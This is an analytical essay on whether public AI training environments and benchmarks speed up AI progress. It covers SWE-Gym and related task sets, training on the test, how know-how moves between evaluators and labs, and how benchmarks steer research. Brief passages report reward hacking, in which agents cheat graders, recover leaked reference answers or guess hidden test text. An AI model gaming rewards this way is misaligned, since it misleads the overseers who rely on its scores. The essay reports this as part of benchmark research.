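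The paper also reports agent results for GLM 4.6, a model with 355 billion parameters, after training on CoreCraft, Surge's simulation of a company. Its score on CoreCraft tasks kept for testing rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. On outside tests, its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1% for retail customer service and from 18.8% to 25.6% for long tasks with many software tools.

These results show that expert-written tasks can train models well, but not that a lab would do worse with substitutes. Mehta and colleagues did not train a second model on 900 prompts with machine-written rubrics. They cite a finding that human rubrics are about 27 percentage points more accurate than machine-written ones, but that finding measures grading accuracy, not gains from training. The ComplexConstraints result also comes from a single training run on a small model, and the researchers warn that the exact size of the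 gains is uncertain. Surge has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

If a good task is worth several ordinary ones, its quality matters most where a lab has few tasks of its own. If each public task were worth five of the lab's own, the gain in the earlier example of a new domain would rise from 5.6 days a year to about 19. In the crowded domain, the gain would still be less than an hour a year.

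The study also shows that a vendor, Surge, already has this skill. Surge used the same process to build a 75-prompt benchmark and a 1,000-prompt training set, but the paper announces the public release of only the benchmark. The benchmark is enough to compare models, and Surge can still sell the expertise that produced the training set.

### How the know-how travels

Labs can learn an evaluator's methods without using the evaluator's tasks. The easiest way is through papers. OpenAI published its instructions to the SWE-bench reviewers and all of the reviewers' labels, and anyone can apply the checklist from Zhu and colleagues. Methods also spread through code. OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers together built new software that runs each task in a container, and Terminal Bench's official repository has adopted an early version of Zeng and colleagues' method for finding weak graders.

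Evaluators also advise labs directly. AXRP's interview with Barnes describes METR advising labs on what to test and which safety measures the results warrant. Labs have in turn given METR early access to models and free use of them. Most of this advice concerns measurement and safety policy, so it probably does little to help labs build training environments.

Staff who change jobs can take more with them, including skills that nobody has written down. In April 2025, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, the company behind the $2,400 estimate of compute per task. All three had worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and runs benchmarks (The Decoder, *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*). In *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), they promised simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, with the aim of automating the whole economy.

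The move shows that people can go from measuring AI to selling training material, but not how much their earlier work helped. Epoch's research may have given the founders a good sense of what models lacked, or they may have relied mostly on skills that other engineers share. Mechanize has advertised at least one job that requires no experience in machine learning or AI. This fits a founder's comment to Barber and Denain that people who write tasks need knowledge of a field and skill in prompting more than knowledge of machine learning.

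People also move between evaluators and labs. Daniel Ziegler, who co-wrote the paper by Kwa and colleagues, was at Anthropic by the time it was published. Barnes had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR, so evaluators also learn from labs.

A published grading method is part of a release, so any acceleration it causes counts toward the estimate as an effect of publishing. Staff moves and private advice can happen even if an evaluator keeps every task secret, so they are a possible downside of training and paying evaluators rather than of publishing environments.

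### Whether labs can do the same work

Labs and vendors can hire the same kinds of experts that evaluators hire. OpenAI found 93 developers to review SWE-bench, and Surge employs experts in several fields. Managing these experts and checking their work are harder than finding them, but evaluators face the same difficulty, usually with less money.

Barnes said in 2024 that datasets are broken by default and that most people avoid the tedious work of checking them. She also saw little evidence that labs had excellent private benchmarks. Her comments support the view that evaluators had rare skills then, but they are weak evidence about 2026 because labs now pay large sums for this kind of work.

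Labs have another advantage in the number of attempts they see during training. An evaluator may see a few attempts at each task by each released model, while a lab may see thousands by its newest one. *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), from Microsoft, describes a system that examines every graded run twice, once for failures that can become training data and once for defects in the environment. A lab that works this way improves its environments as it trains on them. It can still miss the most harmful faults, because an attempt that earns full marks by clever cheating looks like a success until someone reads it.

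For ordinary software tasks, human checking alone is therefore a weak reason to lower the earlier guess that labs could replace 80% of a release. There is a much stronger reason to lower it when an evaluator works out how to grade something that nobody could grade well before, such as the quality of a program's design. Even a lab with good experts would need time to develop an equally good method. If that took another six months, the lab could replace at most half of the method's contribution in the first year.

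## What developers gain by training on public environments

Frontier labs publish almost nothing about the tasks they train on, so most direct evidence of the value of public environments comes from universities and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In their experiments, training on public tasks often raises scores substantially, but the gain depends heavily on how well a team runs the training and how sound the tasks are.

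### From SWE-Gym to the results of 2026

SWE-Gym, from December 2024, was the first public training set to combine real GitHub issues with installed software and working tests. SWE-bench's own training examples came without installed software, so a model could only imitate the human fixes. SWE-Gym took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 processor-core hours to prepare, and contains 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, none of which appear in SWE-bench.

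*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* reports training Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate 491 successful attempts at the tasks by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which attempts would pass. When it chose the best of several attempts at each problem, the score reached 32.0%, then a record for models with public weights. Training the first model on its own successes, with the same agent software, was ineffective, so much of the gain came from imitating stronger closed models.

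*SWE-MILE* (2026) describes how task sets grew from SWE-Gym through R2E-Gym and SWE-smith to collections that cover many programming languages and approach a million tasks. Jain and colleagues reached 51% with R2E-Gym in April 2025, again by choosing among several attempts. By 2026, much smaller models could beat that score with a single attempt per problem.

| Study | Starting model | Training | SWE-bench Verified, before | After |
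|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Imitation of 491 attempts | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | RL on 3,606 unchanged R2E-Gym tasks | 47.4% | 62.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | RL on filtered and repaired tasks from three public sets | 47.4% | 65.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | The same | 56.2% | 65.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | RL on 512 SWE-Gym tasks with their original tests | 57.2% | 60.2% |
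| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | RL on 512 audited SWE-Gym tasks | 57.2% | 62.6% |

The studies used different agent software and slightly different parts of SWE-bench Verified, so small differences between them mean little, but the difference between the starting models is too large to explain that way. A 4-billion-parameter model from 2026 scored 47.4% before any of this extra training, more than twice what SWE-Gym's 32-billion-parameter model scored after it. Most of the improvement in small open models since 2024 must therefore have come from what their developers did before this extra training. The table shows only what a public set adds to a finished model, so it leaves out any contribution public environments made to that earlier work.

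Liu and colleagues achieved the 14.6-point gain from unchanged R2E-Gym tasks with only one machine with eight graphics processors, but they needed a great deal of engineering. In a trial, they trained the model on just 160 tasks that it could already solve some of the time. With two public training programs, SkyRL and Prime-RL, the model reached about 70% on these tasks and then became unstable. Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding attempts that contained malformed commands and fixed mismatches between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights. The model then learned to solve about 96% of the tasks and kept its gains.

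Another team's result suggests how much this work matters. With FrogNano, a competing method, the same 4-billion-parameter model reached only 48.0% to 53.4% when trained on real tasks from two other public sets. It reached 61.5% when FrogNano generated tasks during training, but this took about six times as many attempts as Liu and colleagues used. The comparison is rough because the task sets and agent software differed. Still, a developer who downloads R2E-Gym can't assume a gain of 14.6 points.

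Faulty tasks can also undo some of the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 100 separate problems during training. Models trained on the original SWE-Gym tasks reached a peak average score of 52.5% after 30 updates and fell to 48.0% by the 80th, while models trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. One of the original tasks is to add a warning for programmers who use an outdated feature of the data library pandas. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence that the pandas programmers chose. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, and only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Training on these attempts rewards a model for guessing or remembering pandas' text.

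A common remedy for faulty tasks is to drop every task that the model never solves. Zhang and colleagues found that this leaves the more harmful faults in place. Removing impossible tasks mainly saves computing time, whereas unfair tasks that some attempts pass affect the model's weights. These unfair tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups the model learned from, with or without the filter.

Results also depend on which free task set developers use. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), researchers trained six versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, each to imitate 11,000 attempts from a different public set. On SWE-bench Verified, the version trained on SWE-rebench scored 68.8%, compared with 62.4% for SWE-rebench V2, 62.0% for R2E-Gym and 59.4% for SWE-smith. The ranking changed on Terminal-Bench, where SWE-rebench V2 led these four with 33.7%.

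The researchers' own set, RepoFactory, beat all six public sets on all five benchmarks with slightly fewer attempts. The difference was largest on NL2Repo, where an agent must produce a whole code repository from a written description. Training on RepoFactory gave a score of 46.4%, compared with 22.6% to 24.0% for the same four public sets. A developer therefore gains far more from building environments for a skill that existing sets barely cover than from downloading another collection of bug fixes.

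### Whether the gains carry over to other tests

Results on SWE-bench Pro, which requires larger changes across several files, are mixed. On the benchmark's first version, the small model that Liu and colleagues trained on unchanged R2E-Gym tasks rose from 25.0% to 38.3%. Filtering and repairing tasks from three sets raised the SWE-bench Verified score by another three points but left the SWE-bench Pro score at 38.3%. On the second version, Zhang and colleagues' models scored 53.8% before training, 53.5% after training on the original SWE-Gym tasks, and 56.2% after training on the audited tasks. Scores from individual runs overlapped, so the gap between the two task sets is less certain than the averages suggest.

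Other reports describe gains beyond software. *Tmax* (2026), which released 13,565 environments for command-line work, reports improvements on SWE-bench Verified and AIME, a mathematics competition. Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 coding tasks, and its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) finds that this also made the model better at mathematics, general reasoning and other kinds of agent work.

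The clearest evidence about how skills carry over comes from tasks that are not public. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), who work at Surge AI, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, for about one pass through 1,700 tasks written by the company's experts. The model's score rose on all six outside benchmarks, including from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also completed 5 of the 20 very long tasks in SWE-Marathon, up from 1 before training, although no training task was nearly as long.

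To explain this, Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training. On DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks agents to add features to existing software, the original model's failures were mostly near misses. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task with 20 requirements, the original model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the instructions said and passed every test. On another task, the trained model had to write a program that decompresses files, with no working version to compare against. It wrote a compressor first so it could make its own test files. The researchers conclude that training taught the model to finish and check its work, and that it largely had the technical knowledge already.

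If that explanation is right, public bug-fixing tasks would speed up progress on more than bug fixing, because careful checking is useful in almost any job. But they would also be easier to replace, since a lab could teach the same habits with any of the thousands of other tasks that reward them. For a frontier lab, which already has so many such tasks, this replaceability probably matters more than the broader gains. A small developer with few tasks of any kind would benefit from the broader gains.

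Mehta and colleagues did not train the same model on 1,700 public tasks, so their study cannot show whether a developer should pay for expert work. It does show that a fairly small set of tasks can improve a strong open model. One reason may be the reward, which gives partial credit for each requirement met but falls to zero if the agent breaks anything that worked before. If the reward were only 0 or 1, a model that passes a task 10% of the time would learn nothing from 43% of groups of eight attempts, because all eight would fail. Partial credit avoids much of that loss. Developers can use the same kind of reward in a public environment if its grader reports each test's result, even if the official score is pass or fail.

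### Training on the test

A higher score on a similar test can come from a real improvement or from familiarity with that kind of question. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this using benchmarks with separate training and test questions. They used RL to train some models on the training questions and others on the test questions, then gave all of them the test. Training on the test questions should give a large advantage if models learn the answers to particular questions, but it gave almost none for a model with 7 billion parameters.

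| Benchmark | Before training | After RL on training questions | After RL on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| DeepScaler, harder mathematics | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| HeadQA, healthcare exams | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% |

Chen and colleagues measure the difference with what they call the oracle performance gap. If T is the score after training on the test questions and R the score after training on the training questions, the gap is

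(T − R) / T

The relative gap on HeadQA was (75.6 − 75.2)/75.6, or about 0.5%, and it was at most about 1.1% across all four benchmarks and both model sizes. Imitation produced a much larger gap. On MATH, the same model scored 42.0% after imitating worked solutions to the training questions and 64.2% after training on the test questions, which suggests that it had memorised many answers.

The small gap after RL could mean that RL teaches a skill that works equally well on new questions. Chen and colleagues think it more likely that the training and test questions are so alike that the test can no longer be used to tell a general skill from a narrow one. They also found that models trained on easy mathematics problems did poorly on hard ones, even when their average scores looked respectable, while models trained on hard problems did well on easy ones too.

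The HeadQA results support the less favourable reading. Training on a tenth of the training questions raised the score from 52.2% to 72.9%, most of the way to the final 75.2%. A model is unlikely to learn much medicine from a small set of exam questions when the only feedback is a reward. It more probably learned to apply what it already knew to that exam format.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) tests this idea more directly. They gave every model some RL practice on the type of task being tested, using a method that needs no separate training set. On reasoning tasks, the original models then did nearly as well as versions that other developers had specially trained. Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains reflect familiarity with a type of task, not better reasoning.

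Both studies used tests much simpler than agent environments, and Chen and colleagues' main results come from models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. An agent has to carry out dozens of steps correctly, so familiarity with the format probably accounts for less of its score. Gains on several dissimilar benchmarks, like those in the Surge study, are hard to explain by familiarity alone. Compared with a gain on one closely related benchmark, they are much stronger evidence that a public environment helped developers reach a capability sooner.

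The results also cast doubt on a common safeguard, which is to release some tasks for training and hold back others of the same kind as a test. This stops developers from memorising the test answers. But if agent tasks behave like these benchmarks, a developer who trains by RL on the released tasks will score almost as well on the test as one who trained on the test tasks themselves.

### How benchmarks become training packages

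Some researchers train on the benchmark itself. *Complementary RL* (2026), a study of a new training method, describes RL on 124 tasks selected from SWE-bench Verified. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but the resulting scores no longer measure how well a model handles unfamiliar bugs.

Sharing platforms have made this kind of reuse much easier. Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models, runs the Environments Hub, where developers share environments as Python packages. According to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the company's training program can load a package by name, send it tasks, and receive the finished attempts with their rewards, without changes to the training code. It can also combine several packages in one training run. Developers can use the same packages to test finished models.

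Harbor, the software behind recent versions of Terminal-Bench, also works for both evaluation and training. The project described in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) used it to manage benchmarks and RL training. In one run of about 46 hours, Harbor handled 280 attempts at a time, each limited to 30 minutes. Like Harbor, the environment-building software OpenEnv saves developers from having to connect each environment to their training software themselves. These tools matter most to small teams, which would otherwise spend weeks on that work. Frontier labs have had their own systems for years.

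A package that loads without errors can still have a bad grader. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in teams of agents, using 147 environments. They built most of these themselves and took many others from public sources, and they found problems in nearly all of the public ones. The reward hacks they list include reference answers that leaked to the agents and solutions that agents could recover from the environment itself. Developers therefore need to check even free environments, and a developer without the staff to do this may get worse results than it expects.

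Developers can also train for a public benchmark without using any of its tasks. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an environment that the chipmaker NVIDIA built to make its models better at financial research. The environment covers the capabilities measured by Finance Agent, a benchmark from the evaluation company Vals.ai. NVIDIA compared its training material with the benchmark's list of question categories and generated tasks to fill the gaps. Its agents used the same tools, such as a search of company filings, in training and in evaluation.

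In that case, the useful part of the release was its description of what the benchmark covers. An evaluator who keeps all the tasks secret but publishes detailed categories still helps developers decide what to build.

### What technical reports reveal about training tasks

Makers of open-weight models publish more about their training tasks than closed labs do, although few give a full breakdown. *DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the most exact counts. It lists 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, which confirms the figure Kourabi and Patel reported, and 60,600 other tasks for agents.

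| Type of task | Number | Share | Environment | Where the instructions came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 24,667 | 29% | Real | Existing material |
| Web search | 50,275 | 59% | Real | Generated by models |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 5% | Generated | Generated by models |
| Problems solved in a code notebook | 5,908 | 7% | Real | Existing material |

DeepSeek made its coding tasks by converting millions of public pairs of issues and pull requests. It built the environments itself, so the table does not show any use of SWE-Gym or similar sets. A developer that can build environments this way has little need for another thousand public bug-fixing tasks.

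Several of its Chinese competitors have the same ability. Z.ai used a public tool to turn real software issues into the 10,000 environments described in *GLM-5*, and generated others for command-line work and making slides. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes agents that turned pull requests from permissively licensed GitHub projects into training environments, as well as tasks in app development and the command line. Automated methods also produced the roughly 800,000 tasks in Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*. Mehta and colleagues note that Moonshot combined RL with large-scale generation of agent tasks as early as 2025, for its Kimi K2 model. None of the four companies reports what share of its training environments were ready-made public ones.

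American makers of open-weight models describe more mixing of public and private sources. Reflection drew candidate software tasks for its Beam model from its own pipeline, vendors' private collections and seven public sets, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. This is the clearest case of a well-funded developer using public tasks even though it could make or buy its own, but it does not show how much Beam would have lost without them. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 21 environments and 37 sets of RL data, including the public collection Reasoning Gym. It has released most of the 21 environments, so other developers can now train on material that was once private to NVIDIA.

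OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish comparable lists, so outsiders don't know whether these labs train on public evaluation environments. Testing what their models have memorized cannot show whether they do, because a model that can recite the fix for a SWE-bench task may have learned it either in RL or from GitHub during its initial training on text.

For each well-known public environment, a lab could state whether it trained on the tasks, on material derived from them, or on neither. This would reveal little about its private collection. It would not prove how much an environment helped, but it would identify labs that could not have gained from training on it.

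### Which developers gain most

The formula used earlier implies that a developer gains most from a public release when it has few tasks of its own and could not easily replace the new ones. Suppose a small company has 5,000 bug-fixing tasks, and a release adds 1,000 more, half of which it could have replaced. With the other assumptions unchanged, the company's progress in that domain speeds up by 1%, or about 3.7 days a year, compared with about 10 minutes for the frontier lab with a million tasks.

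Small developers also have less money to buy tasks, especially exclusive ones. At vendors' usual prices, a set the size of SWE-Gym would cost between about $490,000 and $4.9 million. Building SWE-Gym took about 200 hours of skilled work, or $12,000 at $60 an hour, plus computing time. A company that knows how to train a model but not how to build environments therefore saves close to the vendor's price by using a public set, while a team like SWE-Gym's, which could build the set itself, saves much less.

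Developers behind the frontier can also use public environments to copy stronger models. As SWE-Gym did, they can use the graders to find a stronger model's successful attempts, then train their own model on them. The leader in a field doesn't have this advantage because it has no stronger model to copy.

Some developers that are behind can still afford to buy or generate tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that some Chinese labs buy data from Surge, and the makers of DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen can generate tasks in very large numbers. Public environments also do little to reduce the cost of training. Reflection used about 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips for four weeks for the RL stage of Beam's training alone. The largest gains in proportion to size probably go to university groups and young companies that have good engineers and few tasks, but their models rarely compete with the best open models,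 let alone the best closed ones.

The best open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

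None of these figures shows how much public environments have helped. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, offers a more suggestive comparison between eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Their developers may train on material that resembles the public tests, which would fit the evidence on familiarity. In that case, about four months of their apparent progress would be specific to public benchmarks. But the private tests may also cover harder or less common skills, and 17 benchmarks are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

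### Whether faster followers speed up the leaders

Even if public environments mainly help developers behind the frontier, they could speed up progress at the frontier through competition. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes how this might work. Once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls sharply, while the best closed models keep earning money from more valuable tasks that open models cannot yet do. If followers caught up faster, the leader would have less time to profit from each advance and therefore a reason to produce the next one sooner.

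The same pressure could slow the leader. A lab that loses customers to cheap open models has less revenue to spend on research, and investors may pay less for a lead that lasts three months than for one that lasts a year. Leaders may also respond by working on advantages that followers cannot copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Such work could redirect progress without speeding it up overall.

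Followers also help leaders by publishing their methods. DeepSeek published GRPO, ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, and any frontier lab can read both papers. If a public environment helps an open developer discover a better training method a month sooner, the leaders may get it a month sooner too. This effect is easier to trace than competitive pressure because papers have dates and often describe the tasks that led to the discovery.

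Nobody has measured how strongly leaders respond to followers. The LessWrong post finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, so a researcher could check whether leaders released models or cut prices sooner than planned in the following months. But a lab can release a finished model early without having built it any faster, so labs' internal plans would be better evidence if they showed that staff and computing power moved to a project because a competitor had caught up. A researcher could also study a sudden setback that affected only followers, such as the loss of access to chips. If leaders then slowed their spending or releases relative to their plans, competition had probably been pushing them.

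Even a weak response to competition by frontier labs could matter, because their direct gain from public tasks is small in a crowded domain. A developer with DeepSeek's 24,667 coding tasks gains about seven hours a year from 1,000 public ones. If frontier labs moved ahead by one hour for every 40 that such a developer gained, competition would bring them about 10 minutes a year, as much as they gained directly from the tasks.

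## How public benchmarks steer research and investment

A benchmark can affect progress even if nobody trains on its tasks. It can give developers a score to raise, researchers a way to compare methods, and investors a sign of what agents can do. The estimates so far leave out these effects, which could easily matter more than the tasks in a crowded domain.

### Targets, comparisons and money

Funders have long used benchmarks to draw researchers to a problem. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives the example of FERET, a face recognition challenge. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent more than $6.5 million on it between 1993 and 1998 because the Department of Defense wanted the technology.

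AI developers also use benchmarks to make decisions during training. Google and Meta chose the mix of text for their Gemma and Llama 3 models partly by testing different mixes and comparing the benchmark scores. A benchmark can therefore shape a model even if none of its questions are in the training data.

Most benchmarks never have this much influence. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a study of 3,765 benchmarks in which only a small minority came into wide use. Even prominent benchmarks compete intensely for attention, because there are too many for any lab to aim at all of them. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) counts 522, including those that five large developers reported in 267 launch documents between January 2023 and October 2026.

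A shared test also lets researchers compare methods. If one team's agent completes 60% of its own tasks and another team's completes 50% of a different set, nobody knows which method is better. When both teams use the same tasks, others can copy the better method and drop the worse one. But the choice of test affects which method looks better, the problem that gives *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) its name. In the 1960s, chess led AI researchers to focus on searching long sequences of moves, which worked very well for winning games. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns that a single dominant benchmark favours methods that already suit its peculiarities.

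Public benchmarks could increase or reduce investment. A high score may convince investors that a product is close, while a very low one may convince them that it is years off. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* lists the effect as uncertain for this reason. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market and assumes that funders move money towards developers with high scores, but nobody seems to have measured how much investment follows a benchmark result.

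### How developers adapted to two popular tests

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the best evidence that benchmarks influence training. "Training on the test task" means using knowledge of what a test involves to train a model, but not training on the test questions themselves. For example, developers might add question-and-answer material to the training text or choose data by its effect on benchmark scores.

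The researchers tested 56 base models, meaning models that have had only their initial training on text, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, the set of school word problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023, about when developers' reports began to mention such practices. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted the equation

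A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in its initial training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power.

Before testing the models again, the researchers trained each one on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and about 600,000 mathematics problems.

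| Difference in score, at equal computing power | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer models over older ones, after equal practice | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Older models with practice over the same models without it | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |

Practice removed almost all of the newer models' lead, and practice alone gave older models a similar advantage over the same models without it. Another experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models had simply memorised answers. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no significant lead under the usual scoring, which uses the answer a model rates as most probable. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. This suggests they were better at answering multiple-choice questions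 without necessarily having more knowledge.

These results suggest that developers' training had moved towards the kinds of questions in popular tests. They do not prove that the tests caused the change, because developers also had a commercial reason to make models better at answering questions. The results also show that higher scores can come mostly from practice. When models were given equal practice, the improvement since November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of computing power was about a sixth as large as it had been without it.

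The same shift would probably produce more real progress in agents, because an agent that practises running commands and editing files is practising the job itself.

### A model of developers who aim at the score

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), use game theory to work out what a developer should do if it cares only about its published score. In their model, each task f has a weight μ(f) for how much it matters to society, and f(θ) is the score of model θ on that task. The evaluator wants the developer to choose the model with the highest value of

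u(θ) = Σ μ(f) f(θ)

summed over all tasks. The evaluator doesn't know about every task that matters, however. If it announces a fixed list, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published list can guarantee the best result for society when some tasks are missing from it.

Suppose ten skills matter equally, the evaluator has tests for three, and the developer has 30 units of effort. If the evaluator publishes the list, the developer puts 10 units into each of the three skills and none into the other seven. Suppose instead that the evaluator draws a secret task at random, and the developer thinks any of the ten skills could come up. If returns to effort diminish in the same way for every skill, the developer does best to put 3 units into each. Publishing the list more than triples the effort on the listed skills, but total effort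 stays at 30 units.

Secrecy wears off as the developer sees which tasks come up. In the model, the evaluator's possible loss after t rounds with k tasks each is at most proportional to

kt / (kt + F)

where F is the total number of tasks that matter. If F is 1,000 and the evaluator reveals 20 tasks a month, this fraction is 19% after one year and 55% after five. Revealing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. The evaluator can also limit the loss by finding and filling gaps in its tests.

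The researchers checked their reasoning with a simulation of 400 tasks and eight skills, built from a harder version of MMLU. The evaluator knew of only 90 tasks, which covered four of the skills. With secret random tests, a developer that knew about all eight skills and could sample enough tasks came close to the best possible result for society. The developer fell well short of that result when the tests were published, no matter how many tasks the evaluator published.

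This model leaves out customers. A lab whose customers need the other seven skills will not stop working on those skills for a leaderboard, so the model probably overstates how much effort a benchmark redirects. It still shows that if a lab's resources are fixed, a public benchmark speeds up progress on some skills by slowing it on others. Overall progress accelerates only if the benchmark also attracts new resources or helps researchers find better methods. Even if overall progress does not accelerate, an evaluator who publishes a test of a dangerous skill has reason to worry, because progress on that skill may speed up.

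### What earlier contests achieved

One study of an earlier benchmark compares what happened with what would have happened without the benchmark. NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 to help researchers compare search systems. TREC's first test collection had about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest one widely used before. TREC also set standard scoring methods and held a yearly workshop. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) surveyed search researchers about its effects. On average, respondents attributed 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009 to TREC.

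If search had improved at a steady 68% of its actual pace without TREC, those ten years of progress would have taken almost 15. That would be a large effect, but the 32% is an average of opinions, and 91 of the 93 American respondents had used TREC's test collections. The figure also covers the data, methods and workshops together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having a shared target.

TREC's influence seems to have depended on a lack of alternatives. Rowe and colleagues found no other organisation working on the same problems when TREC began. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with reviving the field, but he told them it mattered less for web search from the early 2000s, when search companies were using larger document collections than TREC could offer. Today, frontier labs with hundreds of thousands of private tasks are in much the same position as those search companies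 were.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the most famous example in AI. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, every team in the yearly ImageNet contest mislabelled at least 25% of the images in 2010 and 2011. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argues that, without such benchmarks, the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning. Many researchers distrusted neural networks, and AlexNet's result on a test they all understood began to change their minds.

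CIFAR-10, a much smaller image dataset than ImageNet, may have helped researchers develop AlexNet. Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2025), in *How small is big enough?*, explain that researchers could use CIFAR-10 on personal computers, so they could refine designs such as AlexNet before trying them on ImageNet. The study also examined 28,393 papers that used open datasets and found that those using CIFAR-10 were cited more in early research and in later patents. This is a correlation, and able researchers may have preferred a convenient dataset. Alex Krizhevsky, who built AlexNet, had also helped create CIFAR-10, so its public release mattered less for his team, which would have had the images anyway, than for other researchers.

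A good benchmark can also exist for decades before anyone solves it. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, began in 1994, but its central problem remained largely unsolved until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 in 2020. CASP gave researchers a fair test and made success easy to recognise, but the breakthrough also needed new methods and far more computing power.

### Why fast-rising scores do not settle the question

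Scores on two recent benchmarks have risen fast enough to suggest that developers were aiming at them. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with the hardest in Tier 4.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later best score |
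|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, revised version) |

Both benchmarks keep most of their tasks private, so developers generally could not have made these gains by training on published tasks. The public scores could still have led them to work harder on freelance projects and research mathematics. But the scores would also have risen if labs had ignored both benchmarks and improved their models for other reasons. For instance, Surge AI's training on 1,700 coding tasks raised a model's scores on six outside benchmarks.

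In Anthropic's results for November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while two other leading models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, scored about 21%. Half of the total rise came with this one new model. That could reflect a generally stronger model or a special effort on long projects, and the pattern of gains doesn't show which.

### Comparisons that could isolate the effect

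The most common comparison is between public and private tasks of the same kind. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines a model's "inflation gap" as its score on the public tasks minus its score on a matched private set. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use with 500 public and 500 private tasks, found gaps from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points, with most models doing better on the public half. *GIM* (2026), which tests combinations of mental skills, found that its public and private questions ranked 47 model set-ups almost identically, with a correlation of about 0.97.

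These comparisons measure how much models gain from exposure to particular tasks, not how much benchmarks steer research. If a lab responds to a benchmark by working on tool use in general, scores rise on both halves and the gap stays the same. A benchmark could therefore have a large steering effect even if the gap is zero.

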